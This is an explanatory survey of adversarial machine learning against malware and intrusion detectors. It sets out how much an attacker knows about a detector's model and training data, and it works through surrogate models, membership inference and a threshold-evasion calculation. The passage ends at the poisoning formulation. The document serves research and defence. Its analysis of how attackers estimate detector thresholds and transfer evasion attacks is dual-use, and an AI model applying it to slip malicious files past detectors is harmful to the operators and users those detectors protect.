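# Attacker knowledge of models and of training data in attacks on learned detectors

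## What an attacker can know about a detector

A learned detector is a program that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones using a rule derived from labelled examples. Security companies and network operators use them against malicious files, spam, phishing pages and network intrusions. People whose files or messages a detector blocks have good reason to look for its weaknesses, and the study of how they might exploit those weaknesses is called adversarial machine learning. The survey *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable.

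What an attacker can achieve depends partly on what they know about the model and its training data. Model knowledge covers the detector's architecture (the form of the function it computes), the learning algorithm that produced it, and its parameters (the numbers set during training). Data knowledge covers the examples used to train it. An attacker may have one without the other, since a company may publish a trained detector but keep its training files secret, or train a secret detector on a public collection. Researchers use white-box, gray-box and black-box for full, partial and minimal knowledge, but they often don't say whether they mean knowledge of the model or of the data.

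### From collected files to a verdict

The process of building a malware classifier for Windows programs illustrates where each kind of attacker knowledge comes from. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) surveys this process. PE ("portable executable") is the format of Windows program files.

The builders first collect malicious and benign programs. Companies treat raw malicious files as private property and rarely release them, so an outsider will seldom have the exact collection but may know where much of it came from. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) took their malicious files from three open repositories and their benign ones from standard operating-system installations. After checking for near-duplicates, they had 104,866 files, which they combined with EMBER2024,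 a public data set of 3.2 million programs already converted into numbers.

Each file then needs a label. Builders commonly rely on VirusTotal, a service that returns the verdicts of nearly 70 antivirus engines. Their verdicts sometimes differ, so builders either trust one well-regarded engine or take a vote. The choice of rule is also a fact about the training data, since the same files with different labels would produce a different detector.

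Learning algorithms accept only numbers, so the next step is a feature mapping, a procedure that turns a file into a list of numerical features. Static features come from the file on disk: its bytes, its readable strings, the entries in its header. Dynamic features come from running the program in an isolated environment and recording what it does to files, system settings and the network. An attacker of an image classifier knows that the features are pixels, but program files can be mapped in many ways, and an attacker who doesn't know the mapping may make changes that have no effect. Biggio and Roli give the example of an attacker who inserts code that never runs, which a detector built on dynamic features will not react to. Features describe the training records as well as the detector's input, but they fit better under model knowledge because the detector needs the mapping wherever it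 is used.

In training, the algorithm searches for the parameter values that make the fewest or smallest errors on the labelled examples. An attacker might know only the family of algorithm, for example that the detector is a neural network, or might know the exact architecture. *Spartan Networks* (2018), a paper on hardening neural networks, gives a plausible example of an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. In it, an intruder with a restricted account on the server can read the training code but not the parameter file. An attacker who gets that file can compute the detector's output for any input, privately and as often as they like.

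Finally, the detector computes a score for the file and compares it with a threshold to decide the label. Dolejš and colleagues set this threshold at about 0.60 for their main detector. Some systems show users the score, while others show only the label. In *Baiting AI* (2026), a study of detectors that guard industrial plants, the attacker with partial knowledge sees at most one unreliable alert signal per second and doesn't know the detector's parameters or threshold.

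### Attacks and the means to carry them out

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious file so that an already trained detector classifies it as harmless, while the file keeps its harmful function. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes training data so that the resulting detector makes mistakes. Vendors who continually retrain on incoming files are exposed to poisoning because some of those files come from attackers.

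In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in the training data, without changing the data or the verdicts. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the problem as whether an adversary who has a record x and can query a model trained on a data set D can infer with high confidence that D contained x. In the paper's example, a cancer centre offers predictions to the public, and a successful attack would reveal that a particular person had been a patient. Against a file classifier, a successful attack would reveal that the vendor already had a particular file.

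An attacker therefore uses knowledge of the data to carry out evasion and poisoning, but tries to gain that knowledge through membership inference. Truex and colleagues exclude an attacker who already holds all of D, because membership inference would then be trivial.

The target model is the model under attack. An attacker with query access can submit inputs to it and see its labels or scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) separates methods that need scores from those that need only labels, and reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

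An attacker can also train a surrogate model to stand in for the target model. The data used to train it is called surrogate data. The attacker computes the attack on the surrogate and then tries it on the target, and an attack that succeeds there is said to transfer. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The surrogate need not be a faithful copy of the target. Dolejš and colleagues gave their attacker a surrogate that used a different algorithm from the defender's model and was trained only on public data. It correctly classified about 88 per cent of a held-out set of files, compared with 96 per cent for the defender's model.

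### A notation for partial knowledge

Biggio and Roli write what the attacker knows as a list of four components:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, a set of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each a sample with its label. X is the feature set. f is the learning algorithm, together with the objective function it minimises during training. w is the trained parameters and any hyperparameters, which the builders choose before training. A hat over a letter means the attacker has limited knowledge of that component. For instance, D̂ is surrogate data from a similar source, and ŵ is what the attacker gets by training on it.

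The list then enters a general formula for an attack. Let D_c be the samples that the attacker starts from, Φ(D_c) all the ways in which the attacker is able to modify them (a malicious program must still run afterwards), and A a function that measures how well modified samples D′_c serve the attacker's goal. The optimal attack is

D_c* ∈ arg max A(D′_c, θ), over all D′_c in Φ(D_c).

The attacker's capabilities appear only in Φ and their knowledge only in θ. An attacker whose θ contains estimates, marked with hats, solves the same kind of problem but for a somewhat different detector, and the solution may not transfer to the real one.

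Biggio and Roli name four cases:

- **Perfect knowledge**, θ = (D, X, f, w). The attacker knows everything. Few real attackers do, but the case gives defenders an empirical upper bound on the damage.
- **Limited knowledge with surrogate data**, θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data, and may use the target's own answers to label it.
- **Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner**, θ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). Here the attacker does not know the algorithm either. The case also covers an attacker who does know it but finds it too hard to optimise against directly.
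- **Zero knowledge**, θ = (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

As they explain, the name "zero-knowledge" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Anyone who attacks a malware classifier knows that it classifies malware, and so has some idea of its features and of the sort of files it was trained on. Likewise, an attacker can infer that a network that tells animals apart was trained on pictures of animals. That is why the zero-knowledge case still includes D, written with a hat.

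The hat in D̂ does not indicate how good the surrogate data is. D̂ could be a random half of the vendor's own files or a batch of old malware from somewhere else, and distinguishing the two requires a finer model of partial data. In all four cases, D and w are either both known or both hatted, because an attacker who trains on D̂ can only arrive at ŵ. This leaves two attackers without a name, although the notation can describe them: one with (D̂, X, f, w), who has the real parameters but not the data, and one with (D, X, f, ŵ), who has the data but not the parameters.

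### Two axes

Model knowledge and data knowledge are best treated as separate axes. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) go further in *SoK*. Their framework for attacks on image classifiers separates information about the model, the data, the training process and the defence, and ranks the information within each category. Within the model category, for example, scores rank above labels, because anyone who sees the scores can work out the label. There is no such rule for comparing a thousand training files with the name of the architecture. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also complain that attack and defence papers have long neglected the attacker's knowledge.

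In practice, an attacker can know a model's weights without knowing its training data. Gmail's malware defences include Magika, a model that recognises a file's type and routes the file to a suitable scanner. Google had also released Magika to the public. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) established that the public copy had exactly the same parameters as the one in Gmail at the time. They call an attacker with access to the model and its exact parameters "full whitebox", whether or not the attacker has the training files.

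The clearest example of an attacker who knows the training data but not the model's weights (its parameters) comes from image classification. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the attacker has the same training data as the defender and knows how the defender trains. The attacker runs the attack on a local model whose architecture differs from the target's.

An attacker with even less knowledge of the model may have training data but know neither the model's architecture nor its parameters. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes this attacker in a review of systems that read signals such as brain waves and heartbeats. The black-box attacker in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) knows the least about both the model and the training data. This attacker knows the type of features and can query the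 detector for a score, but does not know its training data, algorithm, architecture or weights.

| | **All training data known** | **Some of it known, or similar data** | **Only the kind of data known** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Architecture and parameters known** | Perfect knowledge in Biggio and Roli | A vendor publishes its detector and names one of its sources of files (invented example) | Known weights, unknown data: Magika in Nasr and colleagues |
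| **Architecture, algorithm or features known, parameters unknown** | Known data, unknown weights: *Ensemble Adversarial Training* | Surrogate-data case in Biggio and Roli; the attacker in Dolejš and colleagues | The intruder with the training code in *Spartan Networks* |
| **At most the feature type and query access** | The data-holding attacker in Wu and colleagues | An attacker with leaked records in Truex and colleagues | The black-box attacker in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* |

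Some of these placements are inferred from what the definitions leave out. The definitions in Nasr and colleagues and in *Spartan Networks* don't mention training data, and the right-hand column is the natural place for an attacker who has been granted none.

An attacker who has all the training data, the algorithm and its settings can repeat the training and get a model close to the target, though randomness in the training will usually keep it from being identical. No attacker can reverse the training to recover the complete data from the parameters. But a finished detector computes its verdicts from its parameters, not its training files, so an attacker who knows the parameters may not need the data to evade it.

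### One word for different attackers

Wu and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the whole training set but has not seen the parameters. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* calls the same attacker black-box, though it acknowledges that its attackers are slightly stronger than its formal definition of black-box allows. Nasr and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who has the parameters but not the data, while NIST lists that attacker among its gray-box examples. NIST's general definition of white-box includes knowledge of the training data, but its later description of white-box evasion includes only the architecture and parameters.

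The meaning of "gray-box" varies most. In *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, a gray-box attacker understands the architecture but has no access to the weights, the prompts or the detector's knowledge base. In *DeepTrust* (2025), on Android malware, the attacker knows the feature extraction completely and the model only in part, and can make unlimited queries. In *Baiting AI*, the attacker knows the family of detector and has recordings of normal operation from a related plant.

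All of these attackers know something about the model. Wu and colleagues use "gray-box" in nearly the opposite sense. In their comparison table, the gray-box attacker has the training data but not the architecture or parameters, though they note in the text that the attacker may have only part of the data. The table's data entry for white-box attackers is a dash, which means that the attack doesn't use that information. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, also define "gray-box" by access to data. Their gray-box attacker can query the model and has a portion of its training set. They add that some work presented as black-box is really gray-box. Their white-box attacker has the full training set, and they admit that this leaves no membership to infer.

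Other authors use "gray-box" to cover knowledge of both the model and the training data. For Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a gray-box attacker has either the architecture without the parameters or similar training data without the weights. In a survey of poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the gray-box attacker knows the features, the architecture, the parameters and the training data, and lacks only knowledge of the defence. This is more than Guo and colleagues require of a white-box attacker. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024), a gray-box attacker sees the parameters of only some of a network's layers, and the definition doesn't depend on knowledge of the architecture or the data.

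A result for "gray-box attacks" can mix the effects of not knowing the model and not knowing the training data. In one regression experiment in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), the gray-box attacker had a substitute data set and the wrong prior (a Bayesian model's initial assumption about its parameters). When the attacks targeted the model's average prediction, weak ones did about as well as with full knowledge, but stronger ones did significantly worse. Because the data and the prior changed together, this comparison can't separate their effects.

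*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke a series of published defences, had already found earlier papers "often overloading the same word" for different threat models. It proposed that a compelling threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access, but did not include training data in this minimum. Ling and colleagues ask anyone who describes a gray-box attack to state what the attacker does and does not know about both the model and the training set.

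Truex and colleagues use all three labels to grade only what the attacker knows about the training data. Their attacker always has the same access to the model, through queries. Black-box knowledge is whatever is public, such as national statistics on who gets which cancer. Grey-box knowledge consists of statistics about the training population itself, such as the average age of patients at the centre whose model is under attack. White-box knowledge is access to real records, perhaps a noisy version or a leaked portion. For the file classifier, the corresponding attackers would have read published reports on malware, learned what share of the vendor's collection is ransomware, or obtained a batch of the vendor's files. Even the strongest attacker has only part of D, and so belongs in the middle column of the grid.

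## How partial knowledge of the data is modelled

Biggio and Roli's D̂ stands for surrogate data of any quality, so researchers need a more detailed description of the attacker's data to predict how well the attacker will do. Several such descriptions exist, some from research on evasion and poisoning and others from research on privacy.

### Some of the real records

The most direct model gives the attacker a subset of the defender's training records. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, measure the subset with a ratio. Let D_S be the data behind the surrogate model and D_V the data behind the target model, which they call the victim. The data overlap is

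|D_S ∩ D_V| / max(|D_S|, |D_V|),

the number of shared records divided by the size of the larger set. It is 0 when the two sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Most earlier research on transfer had assumed an overlap of 1, even when the attacker supposedly knew nothing about the target model. Richards and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since companies often discuss the types of models they use but rarely share their labelled data.

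Each model was trained on half of the available records, so that the overlap could vary while the amount of data stayed the same. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so each model got 30,000. At zero overlap the two models learned from different halves, and at full overlap they learned from the same half. Attack success did not vary with the overlap as one would expect, and a later section describes these results.

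The ratio is easy to interpret when the two sets are the same size, as they are in these experiments, but it can mislead when they aren't. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 training files. An attacker who has only 1,000 of them has an overlap of 0.1, and so does an attacker who has 100,000 files, including all 10,000 of the vendor's. The ratio also doesn't show which records the two sides share, whether both sides label those records the same way, or whether the attacker can tell them from the rest. In the threat model of Richards and colleagues, the attacker can't identify the shared records and has to guess even the size of the overlap.

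An attacker may also know part of the source of the defender's data, which is less than knowing part of the training set. Dolejš and colleagues describe a defender with a private training set D_T and a stream of incoming files D_I. The attacker has a public part of that stream. A decision function labels each incoming file as benign or malicious, or rejects it, and only labelled files join the training set. The attacker can therefore have a file from the stream without knowing whether the defender kept it or how it was labelled.

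When the defender picks training files at random, the attacker can estimate how many of those files they also hold. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026), a paper on what random samples reveal about a database, considers an adversary who knows v of the n entries in a database from which someone draws a sample of size s. The number of known entries in the sample follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and its mean is sv/n. Suppose a vendor trains on 20,000 files picked at random from a pool of 100,000, and the attacker has 5,000 files from the pool. The attacker can expect to hold about 1,000 of the training files, and the true number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, but the attacker does not know which files these are.

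*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) describes partial knowledge by the kind of access an attacker has to the training data, not by the number of records they know. The attacker has read access, write access, or neither. Write access lets them poison the data but doesn't reveal the other records. An attacker who sends malicious traffic hoping the detector will retrain on it can't confirm that it did unless they can also read the training set. An attacker with read access may still have to guess the features, because an organisation may store raw network traffic and compute the features only when it trains. The FAIL model, from research on poisoning, also treats knowledge of the training records separately from knowledge of the features.

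### Similar records

An attacker with none of the defender's records may have others like them. At best, these come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning that the same process could have produced both. Biggio and Roli treat this as the ideal form of surrogate data. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (2024) measures the attacker's knowledge of the distribution by the number of such records they have. It also considers a better-informed attacker, who knows exactly how common each value of a sensitive attribute is in the population.

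An attacker with an unlimited supply of fresh records would in effect know the whole distribution. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption in defining membership inference as a game. A challenger draws n training records independently from a distribution, trains a model on them and flips a coin. The coin decides whether the challenger then picks one record from the training set or from the distribution. The attacker, who is not told which records are in the training set, receives the picked record, the trained model, the training algorithm, the distribution and n, and must guess how the coin fell.

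Fresh records drawn from the same distribution as the training set leave out whatever is peculiar to that set, such as a mislabelled file or an unusual program that the detector has memorised. Matching the distribution is also difficult in practice. In the regression experiment in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, the attacker's data came from the same distribution because the researchers generated both data sets from one known model. Nobody has such a model for malware. Files from a different month or country come from a somewhat different population, and the attacker may not know how different.

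In the weaker version, the attacker's records come from another distribution. In *Baiting AI*, the attacker's recordings come from a related plant that differs from the target in its noise and gains (how strongly equipment reacts to a control signal). *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a paper on poisoning attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a model, labels attackers partly by their knowledge of the data distribution. Its white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and the data distribution, but by this definition need not have seen any training records. Its gray-box attacker knows the subject area and the task, and its black-box attacker has only public models and synthetic data.

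The category "another distribution" is very broad. For a malware detector, both last year's malware and unrelated photographs qualify as surrogate data, though only the malware is likely to be useful. In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) present a framework for attackers who share information. They list two separate factors: the quality of the attacker's data, including its overlap with the training data, and the similarity of its distribution to that of the training data. An increase in either should make an attack transfer better. Separating them makes sense because an attacker may have a few of the vendor's own files among many unrelated ones, or none of the vendor's files but a nearly perfect imitation of the collection.

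### Statistics, single classes and lists of classes

Some attackers know facts about the training records without having any of the records. The hospital attacker in Truex and colleagues, for example, might know the average age of the patients in the training set. *Empirical Differential Privacy* (2019) represents such facts in a general way, as the value of a function g(X) of the unknown database X. The attacker then needs to consider only the possible databases for which g(X) has the known value. An attacker who learns that 40 per cent of a vendor's malware is ransomware can rule out every training set with a different share.

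Many training sets will still be consistent with what the attacker knows. These sets may differ in the ransomware they contain and in how their features are correlated. When researchers simulate this kind of attacker, few of their simulated databases will match the known value exactly. *Empirical Differential Privacy* proposes grouping the values into wider ranges, which makes the privacy estimates less accurate.

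An attacker may have good data for one class and none for the other. The *Baiting AI* attacker has recordings of normal operation but no labelled attacks. A malware author may have plenty of malicious files but little idea which harmless programs the vendor used. How much the missing class matters depends on how the detector learns. Some detectors learn only from normal behaviour and flag whatever departs from it, so an attacker with the right normal recordings isn't missing any training data. If the detector learns a boundary between two classes, an attacker with data for only one class knows roughly where the boundary can't be, but not how far it is from that data.

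The attacker may not even know what the classes are. Many antivirus products name the family to which a malicious file belongs, but Richards and colleagues point out that different products recognise very different sets of families, define them differently and keep changing them. Their other main example is a hospital system that judges pain from patients' faces. A patient trying to obtain drugs could collect pictures of faces but probably wouldn't know which of the many medical definitions of pain the hospital had adopted. Companies may also test new classes before announcing them, and some production models distinguish millions of classes.

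Richards and colleagues vary the overlap between the attacker's and the target's classes separately from the overlap between their records. With CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, each model learns 50 classes, and the researchers choose how many the two models share. An attack can fail because the attacker's list of classes is incomplete, even when the attacker's records are good. If the easiest way to disguise a picture of one breed of dog is to make it resemble another breed, the disguise may fail against a model that has never learned the second breed.

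A detector that only separates harmful from harmless files has no secret list of classes, but the attacker may not know the class balance, the proportion of each class in the training data. Suppose that harmless files have scores centred on 0 and malicious files have scores centred on d, both normally distributed with spread σ. If r is the number of harmless training files for each malicious one, the threshold that gives the fewest errors is

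d/2 + (σ²/d) ln r.

With d = 3σ and equal numbers of each class, the threshold is 1.5σ. With nine harmless files for every malicious one, it rises to about 2.2σ, because harmless files now account for more of the possible errors. An attacker with perfect samples of both classes could therefore misplace the threshold by 0.7σ just by assuming the wrong class balance. The DUMB cases, a set of experiments covered in a later section, vary this balance as well as the data source and model architecture.

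### A probability for each possible training set

The most general model assigns a probability to every training set that the defender might have. The descriptions above are special cases. An attacker who holds some of the real records gives zero probability to training sets that lack them. An attacker who knows an average rules out training sets with a different average, and one who is unsure of the class list divides the probability among several lists.

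*Statistical Privacy* (2025) models partial knowledge with an adversary who knows the distribution that generated each entry in a database and may know some entries exactly. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical guarantee that a published result reveals little about any one person, can then be placed at one end of a range of adversary knowledge, because its adversary knows every entry except one.

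*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "adversarial uncertainty" for what an attacker doesn't know because they lack the training data, and illustrates it with a small example. Each record has N binary features, and the training set contains one legitimate record, which is all ones, and one malicious record, which is all zeros. If the detector checks a single feature, it accepts half of the 2^N possible inputs. An attacker who gets an input past it knows only that the legitimate training record is one of those 2^(N−1) inputs, or one of 512 if there are ten features. A detector that requires all ten features to be 1 accepts only one of the 1,024 possible inputs, so an attacker who finds that input has also found the legitimate training record.

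Sethi and colleagues treat all the candidates as equally likely. Real attackers would know that some combinations of features are much more common than others, so they would be less uncertain than the number of candidates suggests. As Sethi and colleagues say, an attacker who only wants to get past the detector seldom needs a complete picture of the data. The defender still benefits from the attacker's uncertainty, because attacks that look exactly like the legitimate training records are very hard to detect or to train against afterwards.

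The main difficulty with probability models is choosing the probabilities. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls assumptions about an adversary's knowledge "very brittle", because information released later can invalidate them. It adds that treating the data as random samples from some convenient distribution assumes a naive adversary who knows only the general characteristics of the population. A vendor that relied on such a model would have to revise it after every leak. The attacker's probabilities may also be wrong, and might give almost no weight to the vendor's actual training set. This is another form of the problem that arises when an attacker has data from a different distribution.

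### Why some attackers can't be ranked

These attackers can't always be ranked by strength, because two attackers may each know something that the other doesn't. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) arranged attackers loosely on a single scale. It put an attacker with the training data and the network's architecture at the top, one with the architecture and parameter values below that, and one who could only query the network lower still.

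Fenaux and Kerschbaum instead use a partial order, an ordering that may leave some pairs unranked. They represent each item of knowledge by an "information extraction oracle", an imaginary device that takes a query and returns information. One oracle returns the model's parameters, another returns the label of any image the attacker submits, and a third returns the entire training set. An oracle can also track, for example, how many queries the attacker has left.

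An oracle O₁ dominates an oracle O₂, written O₂ ⊏ O₁, according to these rules:

- If both return sets of candidates, O₁ dominates when its set lies inside the other. Knowing that a detector has one of two architectures is better than knowing that it has one of ten, provided that the ten include the two.
- If O₁ returns the exact answer and O₂ returns a set of candidates that includes it, O₁ dominates.
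- If O₂ returns a single item, O₁ dominates when some efficient procedure can always compute that item from what O₁ returns.
- If both return lists, O₁ dominates when each entry in O₂'s list has an entry in O₁'s list that dominates it.

When neither of two oracles dominates the other, an attacker who has both simply gets both answers.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum distinguish three sets of data: 𝒟 is the training data, 𝒟′ is other data from the same distribution, and ℰ is data from any other distribution. An attacker may have any combination of the three, or none, which makes eight possibilities. One combination ranks above another if it contains everything in the other and something more. Having both 𝒟 and 𝒟′ therefore ranks above having either alone. Between 𝒟 alone and 𝒟′ alone, neither ranks above the other, and the same is true of 𝒟′ alone and ℰ alone. Fenaux and Kerschbaum prove this directly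 from the definitions.

The order depends only on whether one attacker could work out what the other has, not on how useful the records are. Nobody can compute a set of fresh records from the training records, or the reverse, so the order ranks neither above the other. Most attackers would surely prefer the training data to similar data, and similar data to unrelated data, but not all would. An attacker who wants a faithful surrogate would choose 𝒟, while one who wants to find out how often a detector errs on files it has never seen would need 𝒟′.

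Unranked pairs also arise when attackers differ in both model knowledge and data knowledge. Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply their categories to projected gradient descent, a standard evasion attack that changes an input in small steps. One version of the attacker has the model's parameters but no data. Another has the training data, the training procedure, the architecture and the model's scores, but not the parameters, and attacks through a separately trained copy of the network. Neither ranks above the other in the partial order, although researchers commonly call the first white-box and the second black-box, as if the first were clearly stronger.

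The framework barely accounts for the amount of data an attacker has. It represents both 25 fresh records and a million as 𝒟′, and it has no oracle for half of the training set. Adding such an oracle requires care with the first rule, under which the smaller set dominates. That rule works for a set of candidates, since fewer candidates mean less uncertainty, but applied to collections of records it would wrongly rank an attacker with 25 training files above one with the same 25 and 375 more. Treating each collection as a single item and applying the third rule fixes this. The attacker with 400 files then dominates, because they can produce the smaller collection by deleting 375 files.

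The third rule needs its own restriction. If 𝒟 and 𝒟′ are fixed in advance, a procedure can ignore its input and print 𝒟′, and the rule would count this as computing 𝒟′ from 𝒟. Salem and colleagues warn of the same problem in privacy games. If the fixed parts of a game determine the right answer, no statement about all possible attackers can hold, because one of them has the answer built in. One way to avoid this is to treat the data sets as random draws and require a procedure that works for every draw.

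### A detector with one threshold

With a very simple detector, one can calculate how useful different kinds of data are. Suppose the detector gives every file a score, and the scores of harmless files are normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ but an unknown mean. The defender averages the scores of n = 10,000 harmless training records and flags any file that scores more than 2σ above this average. The detector will wrongly flag about 2.3 per cent of harmless files.

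The attacker knows the rule but not the defender's average. They have their own m harmless records, drawn independently of the defender's from the same distribution. They average these records' scores, add 2σ, and use the result as their estimate of the threshold. If more harmful files get higher scores, the attacker wants to be as close to the threshold as is safe, so they keep their file's score a margin k below the estimate.

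The attack succeeds if the attacker's average is no more than k above the defender's. The difference between the averages is normally distributed around zero with variance σ²(1/m + 1/n), so the probability of success is

Φ(k / (σ√(1/m + 1/n))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, an attacker who wants to succeed 95 per cent of the time needs a margin of 1.645σ√(1/m + 1/n). With 25 records this is about 0.33σ, and with 400 records about 0.084σ. Sixteen times as much data reduces the margin to roughly a quarter.

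If the attacker's m records are a random sample of the defender's n = 10,000, the two averages have some records in common and tend to err in the same direction. The variance of their difference therefore falls to σ²(1/m − 1/n), and the margin needed for 95 per cent success falls with it.

| Attacker's records | Margin with fresh records | Margin with the defender's own records |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.329σ | 0.329σ |
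| 400 | 0.084σ | 0.081σ |
| 5,000 | 0.028σ | 0.016σ |
| 10,000 | 0.023σ | 0 |

For an attacker with 25 records, it makes almost no difference whether the defender trained on them. An average over 10,000 training records hardly depends on any 25 of them, so they are useful only as a sample of the population. Training records become noticeably more valuable than fresh ones when the attacker has a large share of the training set, but by then the margin is small with either kind.

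The same calculation shows why the overlap ratio isn't enough to describe an attacker. If the two sides share j records, the variance is σ²(1/m + 1/n − 2j/(mn)). An attacker with 25 records, all of them the defender's, has the same overlap of 0.0025 as an attacker with 10,000 records, 25 of them the defender's. But the first needs a margin of 0.33σ and the second only 0.023σ.

A single statistic can be more useful to an attacker than thousands of records. An attacker who learns the average score of the defender's harmless records knows the threshold exactly and needs no margin, whereas one who has 9,999 of the 10,000 records is still very slightly uncertain. An attacker who has only malicious files learns nothing useful from any number of them, because the defender didn't use malicious files to set the threshold.

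The results are much worse for an attacker whose data comes from the wrong population. Suppose that harmless files in the attacker's collection score 0.5σ higher on average than those in the population from which the defender's records come. The attacker's estimate of the threshold is then about 0.5σ too high, and the probability of success becomes

Φ((k − 0.5σ) / (σ√(1/m + 1/n))).

The attacker with 25 records leaves a margof 0.33σ, expecting a 95 per cent chance of success, but succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. The attacker with 400 records leaves 0.084σ and almost never succeeds. The larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the wrong number, so the attacker went closer to the supposed threshold.

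A wider margin would help the attacker only if it were wide enough. With 400 records from the wrong population and the wider margin of 0.33σ, the attacker would still succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. Extra data from that population starts to help when the margin exceeds 0.5σ, and an attacker who doesn't know about the mismatch has no reason to leave so much room. Even with unlimited data from the wrong population, 95 per cent success would take a margin of about 0.52σ. With 25 records from the right population, a margin of 0.33σ is enough, so those records are more useful than any number from the wrong one.

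If the estimate were instead 0.5σ too low, the attacks would nearly always succeed, but the attacker would have toned down the file more than necessary.

### What carries over to other detectors

A larger sample reduces random error but not a difference between two populations, so an attacker of any detector can reach a point where more of the same data brings little or no improvement. Where that point lies and how much the remaining error matters will vary. The example has only one score, so every mistake moves the estimate towards or away from the threshold. When a detector has thousands of features, the attacker can be wrong in many more ways, some of which may not affect the attack.

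The exact margins hold only if both sides know σ. If they also had to estimate σ from their records, the variance would be about three times as large, and the margins would grow to roughly 0.57σ for 25 records and 0.15σ for 400.

Real and fresh records are almost equally useful to the attacker because the detector only takes an average. If the detector instead stored its harmless training files and accepted anything that closely resembled one of them, a single real training file would give the attacker an input that is certain to pass, while a fresh file from the same distribution would give them one that might pass. Large neural networks may fall somewhere between these extremes. Duddu and colleagues note that models behave differently on records inside and outside their training data, and membership inference exploits this difference. For such models, only experiments can show how much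 more a real record helps the attacker than a similar one.

The average is valuable to the attacker because it is the only property of the training data that affects the threshold. Most detectors have no such summary, so an attacker who knew only the average age of patients or the share of ransomware in the training data would still not know most of the decision boundary.

In the example, the attacker also knows the rule. Suppose instead that they had perfect data but believed that the detector flags files at 2.5σ above the average, when it actually flags them at 2σ. Their estimate would again be 0.5σ too high, and their attacks would fail as often as those of an attacker with the same amount of data from the wrong population. The failures alone would not show whether the attacker was wrong about the data or about the model.

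## When knowledge of the model replaces knowledge of the data

In the single-threshold example, an attacker who learned the threshold would need no records, because the attacker used them only to estimate it. Whether this holds for other detectors depends on the attack. One way to find out is to write down the problem the attacker has to solve and see whether D, the training data, appears in it.

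### Evasion

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the evasion problem for a detector with parameters w as

maximise ℓ(y, x′, w) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub.

Here x holds the features of the original malicious file, x′ those of the altered file, and y the true label. The loss ℓ is high when the detector gets the label wrong. The budget ε limits the total change, and the bounds x_lb and x_ub limit each feature separately. For example, the bounds can let an attacker add features to a program but not remove any.

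The training data D affects the attacker's problem only through the parameters w, so any two training sets that produce the same w give the attacker the same problem with the same solutions. An attacker with (D̂, X, f, w), who has the real parameters but not the data, can therefore evade the detector as well as one who knows everything.

This argument holds for any detector, as long as the attacker has everything the detector uses to compute its output, some of which comes directly from the training data. For their Android malware detectors, Demontis and colleagues started with about a million yes-or-no features and kept the 5,000 that best separated malicious from legitimate apps, so an attacker needs to know which features they kept. A support vector machine with a radial kernel compares each input with stored training records, so anyone who has its parameters already has part of the training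 data. Biggio and Roli describe defences that reject inputs too far from the training data. The rejection rule is then part of the detector, so an attacker who has the classifier without the rule doesn't have full knowledge of the model.

Data can still make the search easier. The loss may have many local peaks, and an attacker who climbs from x may get stuck on a low one. For nonlinear detectors, Demontis and colleagues therefore also start the search from a randomly chosen record of the opposite class, moved to the nearest permitted point. The attacker could use any harmless file for this, even one the vendor didn't train on. The vendor's own data matters if the attacker wants the malicious file to keep evading the detector after the vendor next retrains it, because the new parameters will depend on the new training set.

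### Poisoning

The poisoning problem has two levels:

maximise L(D_val, w*) over x′, where w* minimises 𝓛(D_tr ∪ {(x′, y)}, w) over w.

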